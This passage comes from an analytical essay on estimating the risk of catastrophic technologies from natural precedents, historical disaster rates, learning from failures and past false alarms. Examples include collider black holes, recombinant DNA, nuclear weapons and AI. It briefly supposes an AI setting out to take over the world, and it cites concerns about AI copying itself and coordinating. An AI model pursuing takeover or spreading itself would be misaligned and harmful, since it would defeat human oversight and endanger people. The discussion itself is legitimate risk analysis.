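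The hardest quantity to estimate is the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) suggests that the LHC assessment might have a 1-in-10 or 1-in-100 chance of error, and that this largely sets the ceiling on the risk. The risk would reach that ceiling only if every error meant certain catastrophe. A mistake in an argument for safety returns us to our prior estimate of the danger, much as the first-cause reply does, but isn't itself evidence of danger. Jaffe and colleagues made this point about strangelets, where discarding the evidence from the Moon doesn't make a negatively charged strangelet any easier to produce.

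Ord and colleagues were more cautious. Suppose society would tolerate an expected 1,000 deaths from the LHC, and the safety argument had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed. If it were flawed, the chance of disaster would still have to be below 0.15 percent, and they thought nobody should assume a figure that low without a substantive case for it. A physicist could try to make that case. A dangerous black hole requires both extra dimensions of the right kind and a failure of Hawking radiation, and an error about white dwarfs would make neither more likely.

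One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that with no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel. They also recommend adding arguments that don't share the same weak points, and praise Giddings and Mangano for doing so. If the theory that black holes evaporate is wrong, the argument about electric charge still applies, and if that fails too, the survival of stars is still evidence of safety.

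### Genes that cross between species

Biologists had a similar dispute in the 1970s, after they learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, which also lives in the human gut. For example, some scientists feared that a strain carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments, and the next year scientists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules that allowed most of the work to go ahead.

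Bernard Davis, a bacteriologist at Harvard, argued that nature had long been doing these experiments. Bacteria in the gut are surrounded by DNA from dead human cells, and bacteria sometimes take up DNA from their surroundings. Over millions of years they must have produced a great many combinations, and any that gave a bacterium an advantage should already have spread.

Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist at the California Institute of Technology, replied that bacteria and higher organisms might hardly ever exchange genes in nature. If a barrier separated them, researchers would be the first to cross it regularly. They would also choose which genes to move and would grow the resulting organisms in large numbers, whereas natural combinations were mostly accidental and rare.

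Later discoveries supported both sides. Biologists found that genes move between distant branches of life, and that one soil bacterium routinely inserts its own DNA into plants. But in 1977 they found that most genes of higher organisms contain interruptions that bacteria can't edit out, so a stray human gene in a gut bacterium would usually do nothing. This made random transfers look safer, but it also meant that a gene specially prepared to work in bacteria had little natural precedent.

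Direct experiments were more informative about particular dangers. American government scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria, which were far less infectious than the virus. The experiment provided little evidence about other genes, but it didn't rely on guesses about what had happened in animals' guts over millions of years.

### Is the precedent close enough?

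These disputes suggest four questions to ask of any natural precedent.

1. Does the natural process match the technology in every respect that the feared mechanism depends on?
2. Does its product end up somewhere it could do the harm?
3. Has it happened often enough, compared with the planned use of the technology, to rule out a risk worth worrying about?
4. Would a catastrophe have left evidence, and somebody alive to see it?

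The same technology can pass with one precedent and fail with another.

| Feared outcome | Natural precedent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stable black hole from the LHC | Cosmic rays hitting the Earth | Fails the second question for uncharged black holes, which would fly out |
| Stable black hole from the LHC | Cosmic rays hitting white dwarfs | Passes, if the long calculation is right |
| Strangelet from RHIC | Cosmic rays hitting the Moon | Doubtful on the second question, because fast strangelets might break up |
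| Vacuum decay from RHIC | Cosmic-ray collisions across the universe | Fails the fourth question until the Earth's late formation is taken into account |
| Harmful engineered bacterium | Gene exchange in nature | Better for random combinations than for chosen ones |

A difference between a natural event and its technological counterpart matters only if it affects the mechanism that would cause the catastrophe. Colliders have magnets and tunnels and cosmic rays don't, but nobody thinks that magnets make strangelets more dangerous. The difference in speed did matter, and counting more natural events couldn't answer an objection based on it.

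In *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, Strumia (2023) calculates that if our vacuum is unstable, which is still uncertain, triggering its decay would take about 1,000 overlapping Higgs bosons. Collisions between a few particles almost never produce that many together, however energetic they are. Cosmic-ray collisions may be vastly more common than earlier estimates suggested, but they involve few particles, and the many-particle collisions that could trigger decay have never occurred in nature. Strumia speculates that a futuristic collider might arrange one, at energies hundreds of thousands of times the LHC's. The cosmic-ray record would not be evidence that such a collider is safe, because nature has not run the same experiment.

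Ord and colleagues' formula shows how doubt about whether a precedent is truly comparable limits how far it can lower the risk estimate. Suppose somebody would put the risk at 1 in 1,000 without any precedent, and is 99 percent sure that this one is comparable. Enough natural trials can reduce the risk to practically zero if it is comparable, but if it isn't, the trials are irrelevant and the risk is still 1 in 1,000. Overall, the risk can't fall below 1 in 100,000, whether nature has run the experiment a billion times or 10^47 times. To get it any lower, that person has to reduce the 1 percent doubt, as Giddings and Mangano did when they turned from the Earth to stars dense enough to stop a black hole.

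## What lesser disasters and earlier technologies still reveal

Seismologists can use weak earthquakes to estimate how often a strong one will come, even in a town that has never had a ruinous one. History might help with new technologies in the same way. Even if nothing before a technology could have ended civilization, and nature offers no precedent for it, people have lived through many smaller disasters and adapted to many earlier inventions.

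### Eleven disasters since 1500

Jacob Steinhardt's *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts the worst disasters on record. Steinhardt, who studies AI at the University of California, Berkeley, combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and divided each death toll by the world's population when the event began. He left out industrial accidents and other technological disasters because they killed far fewer people. He also left out genocides because the figures for wars already included most of them.

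He found 85 events that killed at least 0.1 percent of humanity. Seventeen of them killed at least 1 percent within a decade, and eleven of those came after 1500, a rate of about 2 percent a year. For disasters that kill at least 10 percent, he puts the rate at about 0.2 percent a year, which implies a 5 percent chance of one in the next 25 years.

No disaster since 1500 has killed 10 percent of humanity, so the figure for 10 percent doesn't come from counting events in that period. *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, Steinhardt's draft of the same study, lists all seventeen disasters. The eleven since 1500 are six famines, three epidemics and the two world wars, and the deadliest, the Second World War, killed 3.1 percent of humanity. Only two of the seventeen killed more than 10 percent. The Plague of Justinian, which began in 541, killed about 15 percent, and the Black Death, which began in 1346,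 killed about 27 percent.

Steinhardt based his 0.2 percent on his finding that the frequency of disasters falls roughly in proportion to 1/r, where r is the share of humanity killed. Disasters ten times as deadly are therefore about a tenth as common. The table compares the seventeen events with what a curve of this shape would predict.

| Share of humanity killed | Events listed | Events predicted from the 1/r curve |
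|---|---|---|
| At least 1% | 17 | 17 (the starting point) |
| At least 2% | 5 | 8.5 |
| At least 4% | 3 | 4.3 |
| At least 10% | 2 | 1.7 |
| At least 25% | 1 | 0.7 |

The fit is rough, as expected with only seventeen events. Counting the largest disasters directly gives a lower rate. The list, which goes back to 230 BC, has two of them in about 2,250 years, or 0.09 percent a year, less than half of Steinhardt's figure.

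Steinhardt has doubts about the data. The rate of disasters appears to jump in the 1500s and again in the 1900s in every category, even famine, which better farming should have made rarer. The most likely explanation is that people kept better records. Small disasters may also be missing from the list. The curve predicts an event killing at least 0.1 percent of humanity about once every five years, but he found only about one every twelve years. He also warns that many historical death tolls are guesswork.

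This record is imperfect, but it can help show whether to measure exposure in years or in economic growth, which an empty record couldn't do. Steinhardt estimates that the world economy has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did between the year 1 and 1900. A steady rate of disasters per doubling would therefore put about eight of the sixteen since the year 1 after 1900, while a steady rate per year would put only about one there. The actual number is four. Historians have probably missed some early disasters, so the true pattern is likely closer to a steady rate per year than this count suggests. Steinhardt also doubts that economic doublings are the right measure, but he would like to see the idea tested properly.

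The last of the eleven ended in 1945. At 2 percent a year, the chance of going the next eighty years without another was still 20 percent, so the gap is only mild evidence that the danger has fallen. Steinhardt attributes the gap to better food supplies and a long peace under American dominance. He hopes the food supplies will last but fears the peace may not.

### Can the curve reach extinction?

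Extending the curve until r is 100 percent seems to overstate the risk of extinction. It gives a yearly chance of 0.02 percent, or 1 in 5,000, which is well above even the loosest bound that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues drew from humanity's long survival, 1 in 14,000 a year. At 1 in 5,000, the chance of lasting 200,000 years would be about 4 in a billion billion.

Near-extinctions have also been rarer than the curve predicts. It predicts about 40 events in 200,000 years that each killed at least 97 percent of humanity. Steinhardt mentions one, a prehistoric population collapse that may have followed the eruption of the Toba supervolcano.

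Our survival since 1500 can't refute a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 5,000, which would have left a 90 percent chance of surviving that long. But anyone who defends the extension by limiting the curve to recent centuries needs a reason to think that extinction became much easier in modern times, and the curve isn't evidence of that.

There are also reasons to expect large disasters to stop short of killing everyone. Steinhardt looked at why animal species seldom go extinct and found that many threats limit themselves. A disease that kills most of its hosts has trouble finding new ones, and predators starve when their prey becomes scarce. The exceptions are diseases that can survive in another species and predators that have something else to eat. If human disasters follow similar rules, their frequency should fall faster than 1/r for the largest disasters. Steinhardt suggests that a log-normal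 curve might also fit his data, which would again make the largest disasters rarer than 1/r implies.

A new technology might not follow the curve, because the curve is based on plagues, wars and famines. If an atomic bomb could have ignited the atmosphere, smaller ignitions that each killed 1 percent of humanity would not have happened first.

We can learn much more from the past about a hazard's risk of causing extinction if the hazard can also cause smaller disasters. Suppose people have used a technology for 50 years without a disaster that killed 1 percent of humanity. By the rule of three, the yearly chance of such a disaster is probably below 6 percent. If disasters from this technology follow the 1/r curve, extinction is a hundred times rarer, so its yearly chance is probably below 0.06 percent. If the technology can only kill everyone or no one, the bound on extinction stays at 6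 percent.

A skeptic can therefore ask why a technology that could kill everybody hasn't yet killed a great many people. The doomsayer may answer that the technology is too new, or that its danger has no smaller version. The second answer fits an engineered virus poorly, because outbreaks can die out at any size.

### What the causes had in common

Steinhardt concludes that being new barely raises a technology's risk above the historical rate, because people have developed many technologies and none has caused a disaster on the scale he considers. He also concludes that a technology deserves more concern if it resembles the things that did cause such disasters. He sorts these into large natural events, organisms that copy themselves and are new to their victims, and groups of people who coordinate to gain land, resources or power. He reasons that to do harm worldwide, a cause must start at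 that scale or be able to reach it, such as by copying itself or coordinating.

His conclusion about technology in general is the record argument with a lower threshold. The first-cause reply works against much of it, because many technologies, such as the telephone and the zip fastener, could not have killed 1 percent of humanity.

But at this threshold a doomsayer can't say that no earlier technology could cause a catastrophe. Ships carried smallpox to Mexico, where an epidemic killed about 1.3 percent of humanity in 1519 and 1520, and armies fought both world wars with industrial weapons. These cases also complicate Steinhardt's claim that no technology has caused such a disaster, since technology contributed to several of the eleven, even if it wasn't the direct cause. He accepts that most large disasters had several causes, so his claim depends on classifying these events as epidemics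 and wars rather than as technological disasters.

The animal extinctions Steinhardt describes better test the idea that a long record of survival can be worthless as evidence about a new cause. Many of the world's large mammals died out between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago. Steinhardt follows a 2006 review by Koch and Barnosky, which attributes the extinctions mainly to humans and partly to a changing climate. According to his draft, Australia and its neighbouring islands lost 67 percent of their large mammal species and North America lost 66 percent, but sub-Saharan Africa lost only 5 percent. African mammals had evolved alongside humans and their ancestors, so they had time to develop defences.

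The mammals of Australia had survived droughts and predators for millions of years before people arrived. Anyone who had used that record to predict their future would have been badly wrong, because it included no exposure to human hunters. The record of African mammals did include such exposure, so it was a much better guide.

Steinhardt found his list of shared traits by studying disasters, however, and most things with the same traits never cause one. Having these traits therefore doesn't make something likely to cause a disaster. Many kinds of viruses and bacteria copy themselves, but only a handful have killed 1 percent of humanity.

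The traits can still raise the estimated chance of disaster if they are rare among technologies. Suppose that 1 technology in 10,000 will cause a disaster on this scale, and that half of those technologies copy themselves, compared with 1 in 100 of all technologies. Learning that a technology copies itself should then raise its chance of causing disaster from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 200, a fifty-fold increase that still leaves disaster unlikely. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good figures for the real ones.

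Steinhardt finds these traits in engineered viruses, which copy themselves, and in nuclear weapons, which resemble natural disasters in their effects and make the worst wars worse. He worries about AI because it can copy itself, adapt quickly and perhaps coordinate better than people do. But he says the harmlessness of other technologies should lower our estimate of the risk from AI. He forecast a 15 percent chance of a disaster killing a tenth of humanity within 25 years, with 5 percentage points based on the historical rate and 10 on his judgment about AI.

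### Safe because people learned

A skeptic might argue that people have made dangerous technologies safe before by learning from their failures. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta, uses jet engines to make this argument. Engineers made them safe by refining the design over decades, without ever finding a general principle for safety, and now a plane with two engines can fly halfway around the world.

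LeCun expects AI to develop in the same gradual way, from systems about as intelligent as a cat or a parrot to more capable ones. He expects the builders to correct guardrails when they fail, and calls it "ridiculous" to think that getting a guardrail slightly wrong would kill us.

The investor Marc Andreessen makes a different argument in *Why AI Will Save the World*, a 2023 essay for his firm a16z. He writes that every important new technology, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic, though he grants that many technologies have also done real harm. LeCun makes the same argument about panics, and mentions the old fear that passengers wouldn't be able to breathe on a train going 50 kilometres an hour.

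According to *AI Risk and Survivorship Bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the argument from past panics depends on a biased sample. Andreessen and LeCun list fire, writing, printing, trains and computers, all of which turned out to be safe enough to keep. They leave out airships, pesticides that poisoned people and food additives that caused cancer, where the warnings were right. (This is bias in choosing which technologies to list, and it would exist even if no disaster could ever kill the observers.)

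The objection is effective against the argument from panics but much less so against the argument from trial and error. Airships and some pesticides were dangerous, and people stopped using them after finding out, so LeCun could count them as examples of successful learning.

A commenter under the post defends trial and error because there are usually many more wrong ways to build something than right ones, and people find the right ones by trying. Engines caught fire many times before engineers added firewalls and extinguishers. "Worst case you burn down Chicago," the commenter writes, but adds that the method works only if people can clean up after a flaw they discover late. The reply was that nobody can assume AI belongs with the technologies people managed to improve.

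Suppose that a new machine has a 10 percent chance of failing each year, and that engineers learn enough from each failure to halve that chance. After three failures, the yearly chance is down to about 1 percent. But if the first failure would kill everyone, engineers could never learn from it. The yearly chance would stay at 10 percent, and the chance of catastrophe within twenty years would be 88 percent. The relevant evidence would then be how often early versions of a technology failed, rather than the safety record of mature ones such as modern jet engines. Early boilers, aircraft and rockets failed often.

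Small failures can still teach people what they need to know before a large one is possible. This is the best reason for LeCun's confidence, since he expects weak systems to come first. But the lessons apply to powerful systems only if weak ones can fail in the same way.

Experience with an earlier technology sometimes can't reveal a mistake about a later one. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo in the Pacific. As Nielsen recounts in *Which Future?* (2026), its designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, and the fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. The designers had assumed that most of the lithium in the fuel wouldn't react. Earlier American tests hadn't revealed the mistake because those bombs hadn't relied on that fuel. The physicists could correct their calculations afterwards, which they couldn't have done if the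 mistake had been in the report on whether a bomb would ignite the air.

The frequent failure of new machines supports the skeptic in another way. A commenter under *Memetic Judo #1*, an online list of replies to the record argument, points out that prototypes usually break down, often for trivial reasons. An AI that set out to take over the world would have to defeat much better-armed opponents without breaking down first. This is a fair reason to doubt any catastrophe that requires a machine to work well, but not one that a malfunction could cause.

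People can also act before the first disaster. Will Petillo, in a passage added to *Memetic Judo #1*, points out that governments responded to early warnings about the ozone layer and prevented the worst. He says much the same about nuclear war, despite "several terrifying near-misses". If he is right, some catastrophes have never happened partly because people took the warnings seriously, so their absence is not a reason to ignore the next warning.

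### The growing reach of the worst accident

*Memetic Judo #1* credits Connor Leahy, founder of the AI safety company Conjecture, with the idea that technology has a "blast radius", meaning the most damage it can do, whether on purpose or by accident. This radius has grown as technology has advanced. A sword can do more damage than a club, and gunpowder more than a sword. An explosion in a TNT factory can destroy a city block, and a nuclear arsenal can level many cities. If the trend continues, the radius will eventually cover the whole Earth.

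Leahy's remarks on the Clearer Thinking podcast in 2023 suggest why technology might continue to become more powerful. He said that intelligence made humans powerful by letting them build technology and control their surroundings. More intelligence, in people or machines, could be expected to produce more powerful technology.

Like the record argument, this is an induction from history, but it is based on the greatest damage a technology could do rather than on how often disasters have happened. It supports the doomsayer's claim about the past without circular reasoning, since swords and gunpowder plainly couldn't have reached everyone on Earth.

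The argument is weaker as a forecast. The greatest damage that technology can do will hardly ever shrink, because people seldom forget how to make a weapon, but it can stop growing. Similarly, the world record for the 100 metres can only get faster, but nobody expects it to reach zero. The largest bomb ever tested dates from 1961. *Memetic Judo #1* itself warns against assuming that trends will continue, and that warning also applies to the damage technology can do. Its example is America's horses and mules, whose numbers collapsed in the twentieth century.

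Deaths have not kept pace with destructive power either. The two deadliest events on Steinhardt's list were plagues that struck before cannons could knock down city walls. Weapons have become far more powerful, but no disaster since then has killed a tenth of humanity. One reason may be that defences improve too. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun described history as a contest in which every advance meets a countermeasure. Fridman mostly agreed but called nuclear weapons an exception, because it mattered so much who got them first.

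Even if the trend continues, we can't tell from it which technology will be the first to affect the whole Earth. Anyone who says it will be mirror bacteria or AI still has to explain how. Steinhardt's traits are more useful for that than a list of ever larger explosions, because something that copies itself can spread around the world from a very small start.

Leahy's trend also matters for LeCun's hope that people will keep learning from failures. After an explosion in a TNT factory, the owners of other factories can change how they store explosives. As the worst possible accident grows, it would leave fewer people unharmed to make such changes, so engineers would have to find more of their mistakes by calculation or in small tests.

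## Whether earlier false claims of a first cause count against a new one

Even if a doomsayer shows that a new technology differs from everything before it in a way that matters, a skeptic can answer that earlier doomsayers said the same about earlier technologies. The dispute is then about the track record of people who claimed that the past no longer applied.

In a 2006 Econlib post, Caplan answered the objection "That was then, this is now" by pointing to past upheavals. People had moved from hunting and gathering to farming, industry and the information age, and from tribes to city-states, monarchy and democracy. At each step, he wrote, someone could have "semi-plausibly" denied that the past was still a useful guide, and would have been wrong.

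The first-cause reply doesn't answer this, because even if no earlier technology could have caused the catastrophe, people did claim that some would, and we can check how those claims turned out. But Caplan wrote only that someone *could* have made the claim at each of his six steps, and he named nobody who did. He was also too quick to say that they would all have been wrong. Anyone who said in July 1945 that no single bomb would ever destroy a city, because none ever had, was proved wrong within weeks. People who say "this is now" are often right about smaller things. Only claims about the end of civilization or humanity have always failed, so those are the ones to examine.

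### Baldwin and the bomber

On 10 November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former and future prime minister, closed a House of Commons debate on disarmament by arguing that "the bomber will always get through" (Baldwin 1932, *A Fear for the Future*). He said that civilians had escaped the worst dangers of war before the First World War, but that in the next war an enemy would be able to bomb any town within reach of an airfield in the first five minutes. He expected that defenders would have to search up to hundreds of cubic miles of sky, perhaps through cloud, for bombers flying at 20,000 feet or higher.

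Baldwin's claim was about a first cause. According to Hansard, he said that after "hundreds of millions of years" of human life, only his own generation had mastered the air. He overstated the age of humanity about a thousandfold, but that doesn't affect his point. He predicted the end of European civilization, not human extinction.

He knew of at least three inventions that people had proposed during the First World War and never used, and he hoped the young might come to reject the bomber too. They didn't, so the Second World War was a fair test of his forecast. Bombers did get through to London and Dresden, but Landau-Taylor estimates in his Palladium essay that new weapons such as tanks and aircraft probably caused less than a tenth of the war's deaths.

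Baldwin's claim about defence was becoming outdated before the war started. Hansard's *air defence* records a member asking him in 1936, when he was prime minister again, whether better defences had falsified his statement. He reported "valuable progress" but would not give details. Britain was then secretly developing radar, which could find aircraft through cloud.

### Russell's odds

In a news report reprinted in International Socialist Review (1958), the philosopher Bertrand Russell gave the human race an even chance of still existing in forty years. In a Playboy interview, *Bertrand Russell* (1963), he put the odds at about three to one against humanity surviving the century. If the danger was the same every year, the first forecast implies a yearly risk of about 1.7 percent and the second about 3.7 percent.

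Russell thought the danger was new because earlier wars, though appallingly destructive, had left people who could rebuild, whereas humanity now faced "total obliteration in a single day". When the interviewer asked how many people a nuclear war would kill, he said at least half the population of America and Russia, and everyone in Britain and Western Europe. That would have been by far the worst disaster in history, but most of humanity lived elsewhere, and he did not explain how the rest would die.

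Humanity's survival to the year 2000 counts only moderately against Russell. His odds gave survival a 1-in-4 chance, while the view that nuclear weapons posed almost no danger of extinction made it nearly certain. Someone who thought the two views equally likely in 1963 should have given Russell's a probability of 20 percent by 2000. Those years also didn't test his claim about what a nuclear war would do, because nobody fought one.

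An earlier warning of his is even harder to score. According to Playboy, he told a crowd in Trafalgar Square in October 1961 that they would be lucky if any of them were alive in a year. When the interviewer reminded him of this, he answered that "we have been extremely lucky so far". The year he had named ended in the month of the Cuban missile crisis, which gives his answer some support, even if it can sound like an excuse. But people's survival can neither disprove nor confirm a forecast that they will need luck to survive.

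### Famine, nanotechnology and the ozone layer

Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) is a clearer failure. In Landau-Taylor's summary, Ehrlich argued that better farming, sanitation and medicine had let the population grow beyond what the Earth could support, and that mass starvation and collapse would follow in the 1970s. Famine was ancient, so the new factor was the number of people to feed. Ehrlich expected hundreds of millions of deaths, far short of extinction. There were famines in the 1970s, but none on that scale, and the population has more than doubled since he wrote.

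Ehrlich had written that the famines would come whatever emergency programmes anyone launched. His admirers therefore can't defend the forecast by saying that high-yield wheat and rice prevented them.

In 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he expected it to end in human extinction by default. By nanotechnology he meant machines that build things atom by atom and might be able to copy themselves. No such machines have appeared, so he was wrong about the date, but his prediction about their effects remains untested. Landau-Taylor reports that he now deliberately gives no dates for superhuman AI. That is sensible if he can't know the date, but it also means that he can't be proved wrong by a deadline passing.

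The warning about the ozone layer belongs in another class. In the 1970s chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the layer that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. By 1985 scientists had measured severe losses over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments agreed to limit the chemicals. The chemists had described what would happen if people went on releasing them. People largely stopped, so the fact that the worst predictions didn't come true doesn't count against the warning.

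The Palladium essay lists the replacement of these chemicals, along with air scrubbers and lined landfills, among industry's successes against pollution, but it also treats pollution as one of the apocalypses that never came. Both can be true, since toxic waste was probably never likely to make the world "uninhabitable". But if the warning led people to prevent some of the harm, we can't count the whole warning as a false alarm.

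| Warning | What was new | Harm predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baldwin, 1932 | Bombers that nobody could stop | End of European civilization | Right about raids on cities, wrong about the result |
| Russell, 1958 and 1963 | Weapons able to kill everyone in a day | Extinction | Dates passed without a nuclear war; the danger is still open |
| Ehrlich, 1968 | More people than farms could feed | Mass starvation and collapse | False |
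| Yudkowsky, 1999 | Machines that copy themselves | Extinction | Wrong date; the claim about the machines is still open |
| Ozone depletion, 1970s | Long-lived industrial chemicals | More cancer, damage to crops and wildlife | Largely averted |

Only Baldwin's and Ehrlich's warnings have had a proper test, and neither man predicted extinction. The skeptic can add two fears of extinction that were also tested, that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere and that a particle collider would create a black hole that destroyed the Earth. But physicists had rejected both beforehand.

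### What five or twenty false alarms prove

Suppose the skeptic has found five false claims that a new technology would end civilization. By Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that the next such claim is true is 1/7. After twenty false claims, it is 1/22, or about 4.5 percent.

Those probabilities don't yet include the evidence for the new claim. After five false alarms, a chance of 1/7 means odds of 1 to 6. If the doomsayer then produces evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10, the odds become 10 to 6, a probability of about 63 percent. After twenty false alarms, the same evidence raises the probability from 1/22 to about 32 percent. Reaching an even chance takes a likelihood ratio of 6 in the first case and 21 in the second. A history of false alarms therefore means a new claim needs stronger evidence, but the skeptic still has to examine that evidence.

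A 4.5 percent chance that everyone will die is still high. Few people would board an aircraft with that chance of crashing. The figure depends on Laplace's uniform prior, and using Jeffreys's prior instead lowers it to 1 in 42, or about 2.4 percent. Someone who starts from a much lower prior will end up with a lower probability still, but mostly because of that prior rather than the false alarms.

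The number of trials is also doubtful. If we count only the warnings in the table that events have tested, there are two, and the chance that the next one is true is 1/4. Adding the burning air and the collider makes four and lowers the chance to 1/6. Russell's case could be counted or left out, because his forecast of extinction by 2000 failed, but that doesn't show he was wrong about what a nuclear war could do.

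Landau-Taylor makes much the same distinction. He says most predictions of techno-apocalypse begin with intellectuals describing something that really would destroy civilization if it went far enough, and that the description is usually sound. For example, enough radioactive cobalt spread over the whole Earth would kill everyone outside a shelter. The mistake, in his view, is to conclude that the catastrophe is coming soon. If he is right, a record of false alarms should make people distrust predicted dates and high probabilities more than claims about what a technology could do at its worst.

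The skeptic's rejoinder also creates a problem for the record argument. If Baldwin was wrong because bombers could never have ended civilization, surviving them is no evidence about technologies that could. If bombers were capable of it, surviving them is some evidence of safety, but Baldwin was right about what they could do. A skeptic can't fully count the same case both as a false claim about capability and as survival of a capable technology. Each technology that proves incapable also supports the doomsayer's premise that nothing earlier could have caused the catastrophe. The false claims do, however, make the doomsayer less credible in saying that a new technology can.

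How much damage they do depends on how many technologies nobody warned about. Suppose that 1 technology in 1,000 is dangerous, and that doomsayers warn about that one and also about 20 harmless ones. They have been wrong 20 times out of 21. Yet a technology they warn about has a 1-in-21 chance of being dangerous, compared with 1 in 1,000 for a technology picked at random. Their warning has made the danger almost fifty times as probable. If they had warned about all 1,000, their warnings would be worthless. (A smoke alarm that goes off whenever somebody makes toast is annoying, but it is more use than one that rings all day.)

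### Who chose the list?

Anyone who argues from false alarms has to choose which ones to mention. Alexander wrote an essay about the argument that AI will be fine because people once feared coffee and coffee turned out to be fine. He compared it to concluding that AI must be a kind of fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish.

Alexander then looks for a better version of the argument. The coffee story might show that warnings can be wrong, but he replies that this refutes only people who claim to be certain, and few do. Or the story might stand for many other needless panics. In that case, he argues, somebody would have to show that people panic needlessly more often than they ignore real dangers. Ignored dangers are easy to list too, such as tobacco, lead in petrol and the growing tension in Europe before 1914. He thinks that nobody has made the comparison and that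 it may be impossible.

He noticed the same fault on his own side. He had once admired a story that the computer scientist Stuart Russell tells about the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. The story is meant to warn against calling superintelligent AI impossible, but it is a single chosen case, and people have been right to call many things impossible, including perpetual motion machines.

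A list of false alarms can be almost worthless as evidence if its author chose which cases to include. Alexander gives the example of someone looking for reasons to think Russia will win its war in Ukraine, who reports that Russia has good tanks. If a hundred such factors matter, each side will be ahead on some of them, so a determined advocate could find one for either side. Similarly, a skeptic who looks for twenty false alarms will find them whether history also contains five true warnings or five hundred, so the list gives a likelihood ratio close to 1 between those two possibilities.

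The Palladium list is better than that, because Landau-Taylor set out to trace the fears that the Western public took up, whatever became of them. But the public doesn't choose its fears by weighing evidence. Landau-Taylor thinks a fear spreads if it fits a story about civilization destroyed by its own pride and capable activists decide to push it. He leaves out engineered pandemics and accelerator disasters as too obscure. A high failure rate among popular fears is a good reason to ignore a fear's popularity, but a weaker reason to dismiss a fear that specialists reached by studying a mechanism.

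Some of the "false" alarms may have been correct. Alexander notes that kings feared coffee houses would lead to revolution, and that people did use them to organize revolutions in England and France. algon33 makes the more sweeping claim that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works. Neither example makes extinction more likely, but they suggest that skeptics often call an old warning ridiculous without checking what people had warned of.

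### Why a true warning would come last

Nobody would survive to record that a forecast of extinction had come true, so all the forecasts before a true one would have been false or averted. A skeptic could therefore truthfully say "they have always been wrong" whether the world was about to end or had never been in danger.

Earlier false alarms can still be evidence. Suppose you try ten keys in a locked door, with a 50 percent chance that one of them fits. If one does, it will be the first to succeed, because you stop trying once the door opens. If the first nine fail, the chance that any of the ten fits drops from 50 percent to about 9 percent, so the failures are strong evidence that you have the wrong bunch. But the chance that the tenth key fits rises from 5 percent to about 9 percent, because it is the only one left.

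Laplace's rule gives the opposite result, that each failure lowers the chance of success on the next trial. It treats each trial as a fresh draw from an endless supply, whereas a bunch of keys has a fixed number, and at most one fits. Technology is more like the endless supply. Nobody has a complete list of future inventions or knows that one of them must be fatal, so a doomsayer has no grounds for saying that the danger grows with each false alarm.

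But Laplace's rule also assumes that every trial has the same chance of success, which favours the skeptic. If technology has become more destructive since 1932, as Landau-Taylor and Leahy both hold, a claim made today starts with a better chance of being true than Baldwin's did, and the older failures should count for less against it.

### Can our own time be special?

A broader version of the rejoinder can be made without a list of past warnings. Calling something the first capable cause implies that we live at an exceptional moment, and most people who have ever lived did not. In *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, the essayist Freddie deBoer noted that our species is about 250,000 years old and supposed that it would last another 50,000. A hundred-year life covers a tiny part of that span. He asked why anyone should expect it to include the most important period in history, especially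 as people tend to overrate their own times. He accepted that an era could be special but wanted extraordinary evidence for it. His main target was talk of an imminent AI revolution.

One reader compared this to a passenger who recalls that only about one flight in ten million ends in the loss of the aircraft, and ignores the wing that has just come off. The lost wing in this comparison stands for nuclear weapons.

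In *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, Alexander first corrected deBoer's arithmetic. A hundred years is 0.033 percent of 300,000 years, not 0.33 percent. He then objected that this figure is right only for events that are equally likely in any year, such as asteroid strikes. Other events depend on how many people are alive, and about 7 percent of all humans who have ever lived are alive now. Inventions depend on technical and economic progress. Judging by the logarithm of world output, which measures proportional growth, about 20 percent of all progress has happened in deBoer's lifetime.

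Alexander used such measures to guess a 15 percent chance that the greatest advance so far would fall within deBoer's life. He doubled this to about 30 percent for a third change as large as the rise of farming or industry, because two such changes have already happened. The answer depends mostly on what one counts, as it does with Bostrom's urn.

These numbers show that deBoer's is too low for inventions, but they aren't reliable forecasts. They measure how much past progress fell within a lifetime, and using them to predict the future requires assuming that it will follow the same pattern. Alexander sees a similar gap in his own figure for the apocalypse. If the world ended tomorrow, 7 percent of all the people who had ever lived would be alive to see it, so nobody should call living through the apocalypse absurdly improbable. But that share isn't the probability that the world will end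 tomorrow, or this century. He offers 7 percent as the probability for this century only tentatively and says he doesn't know how to calculate it.

deBoer replied in *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe* that, by Alexander's reasoning, somebody in the 1810s, 1860s or 1910s had just as much cause to think their times extraordinary. He also argued that progress has slowed. The share of American babies who died in their first year fell from about 15 percent in the 1910s to 2.6 percent in 1960, then to 0.6 percent in 2010, a much smaller improvement. In a later essay, *The Rage of the AI Guy*, he called the belief in a coming great rupture "relentlessly repetitive" in human history.

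His own account of progress counts against his principle, though. He holds that life changed more between about 1870 and 1970 than it has since, and people in the 1910s who thought they lived in extraordinary times were right. Yet that century is also 0.033 percent of 300,000 years, so an American who followed the principle in 1910 would have expected nothing unusual and would not have anticipated antibiotics, electric light in almost every home or the atomic bomb.

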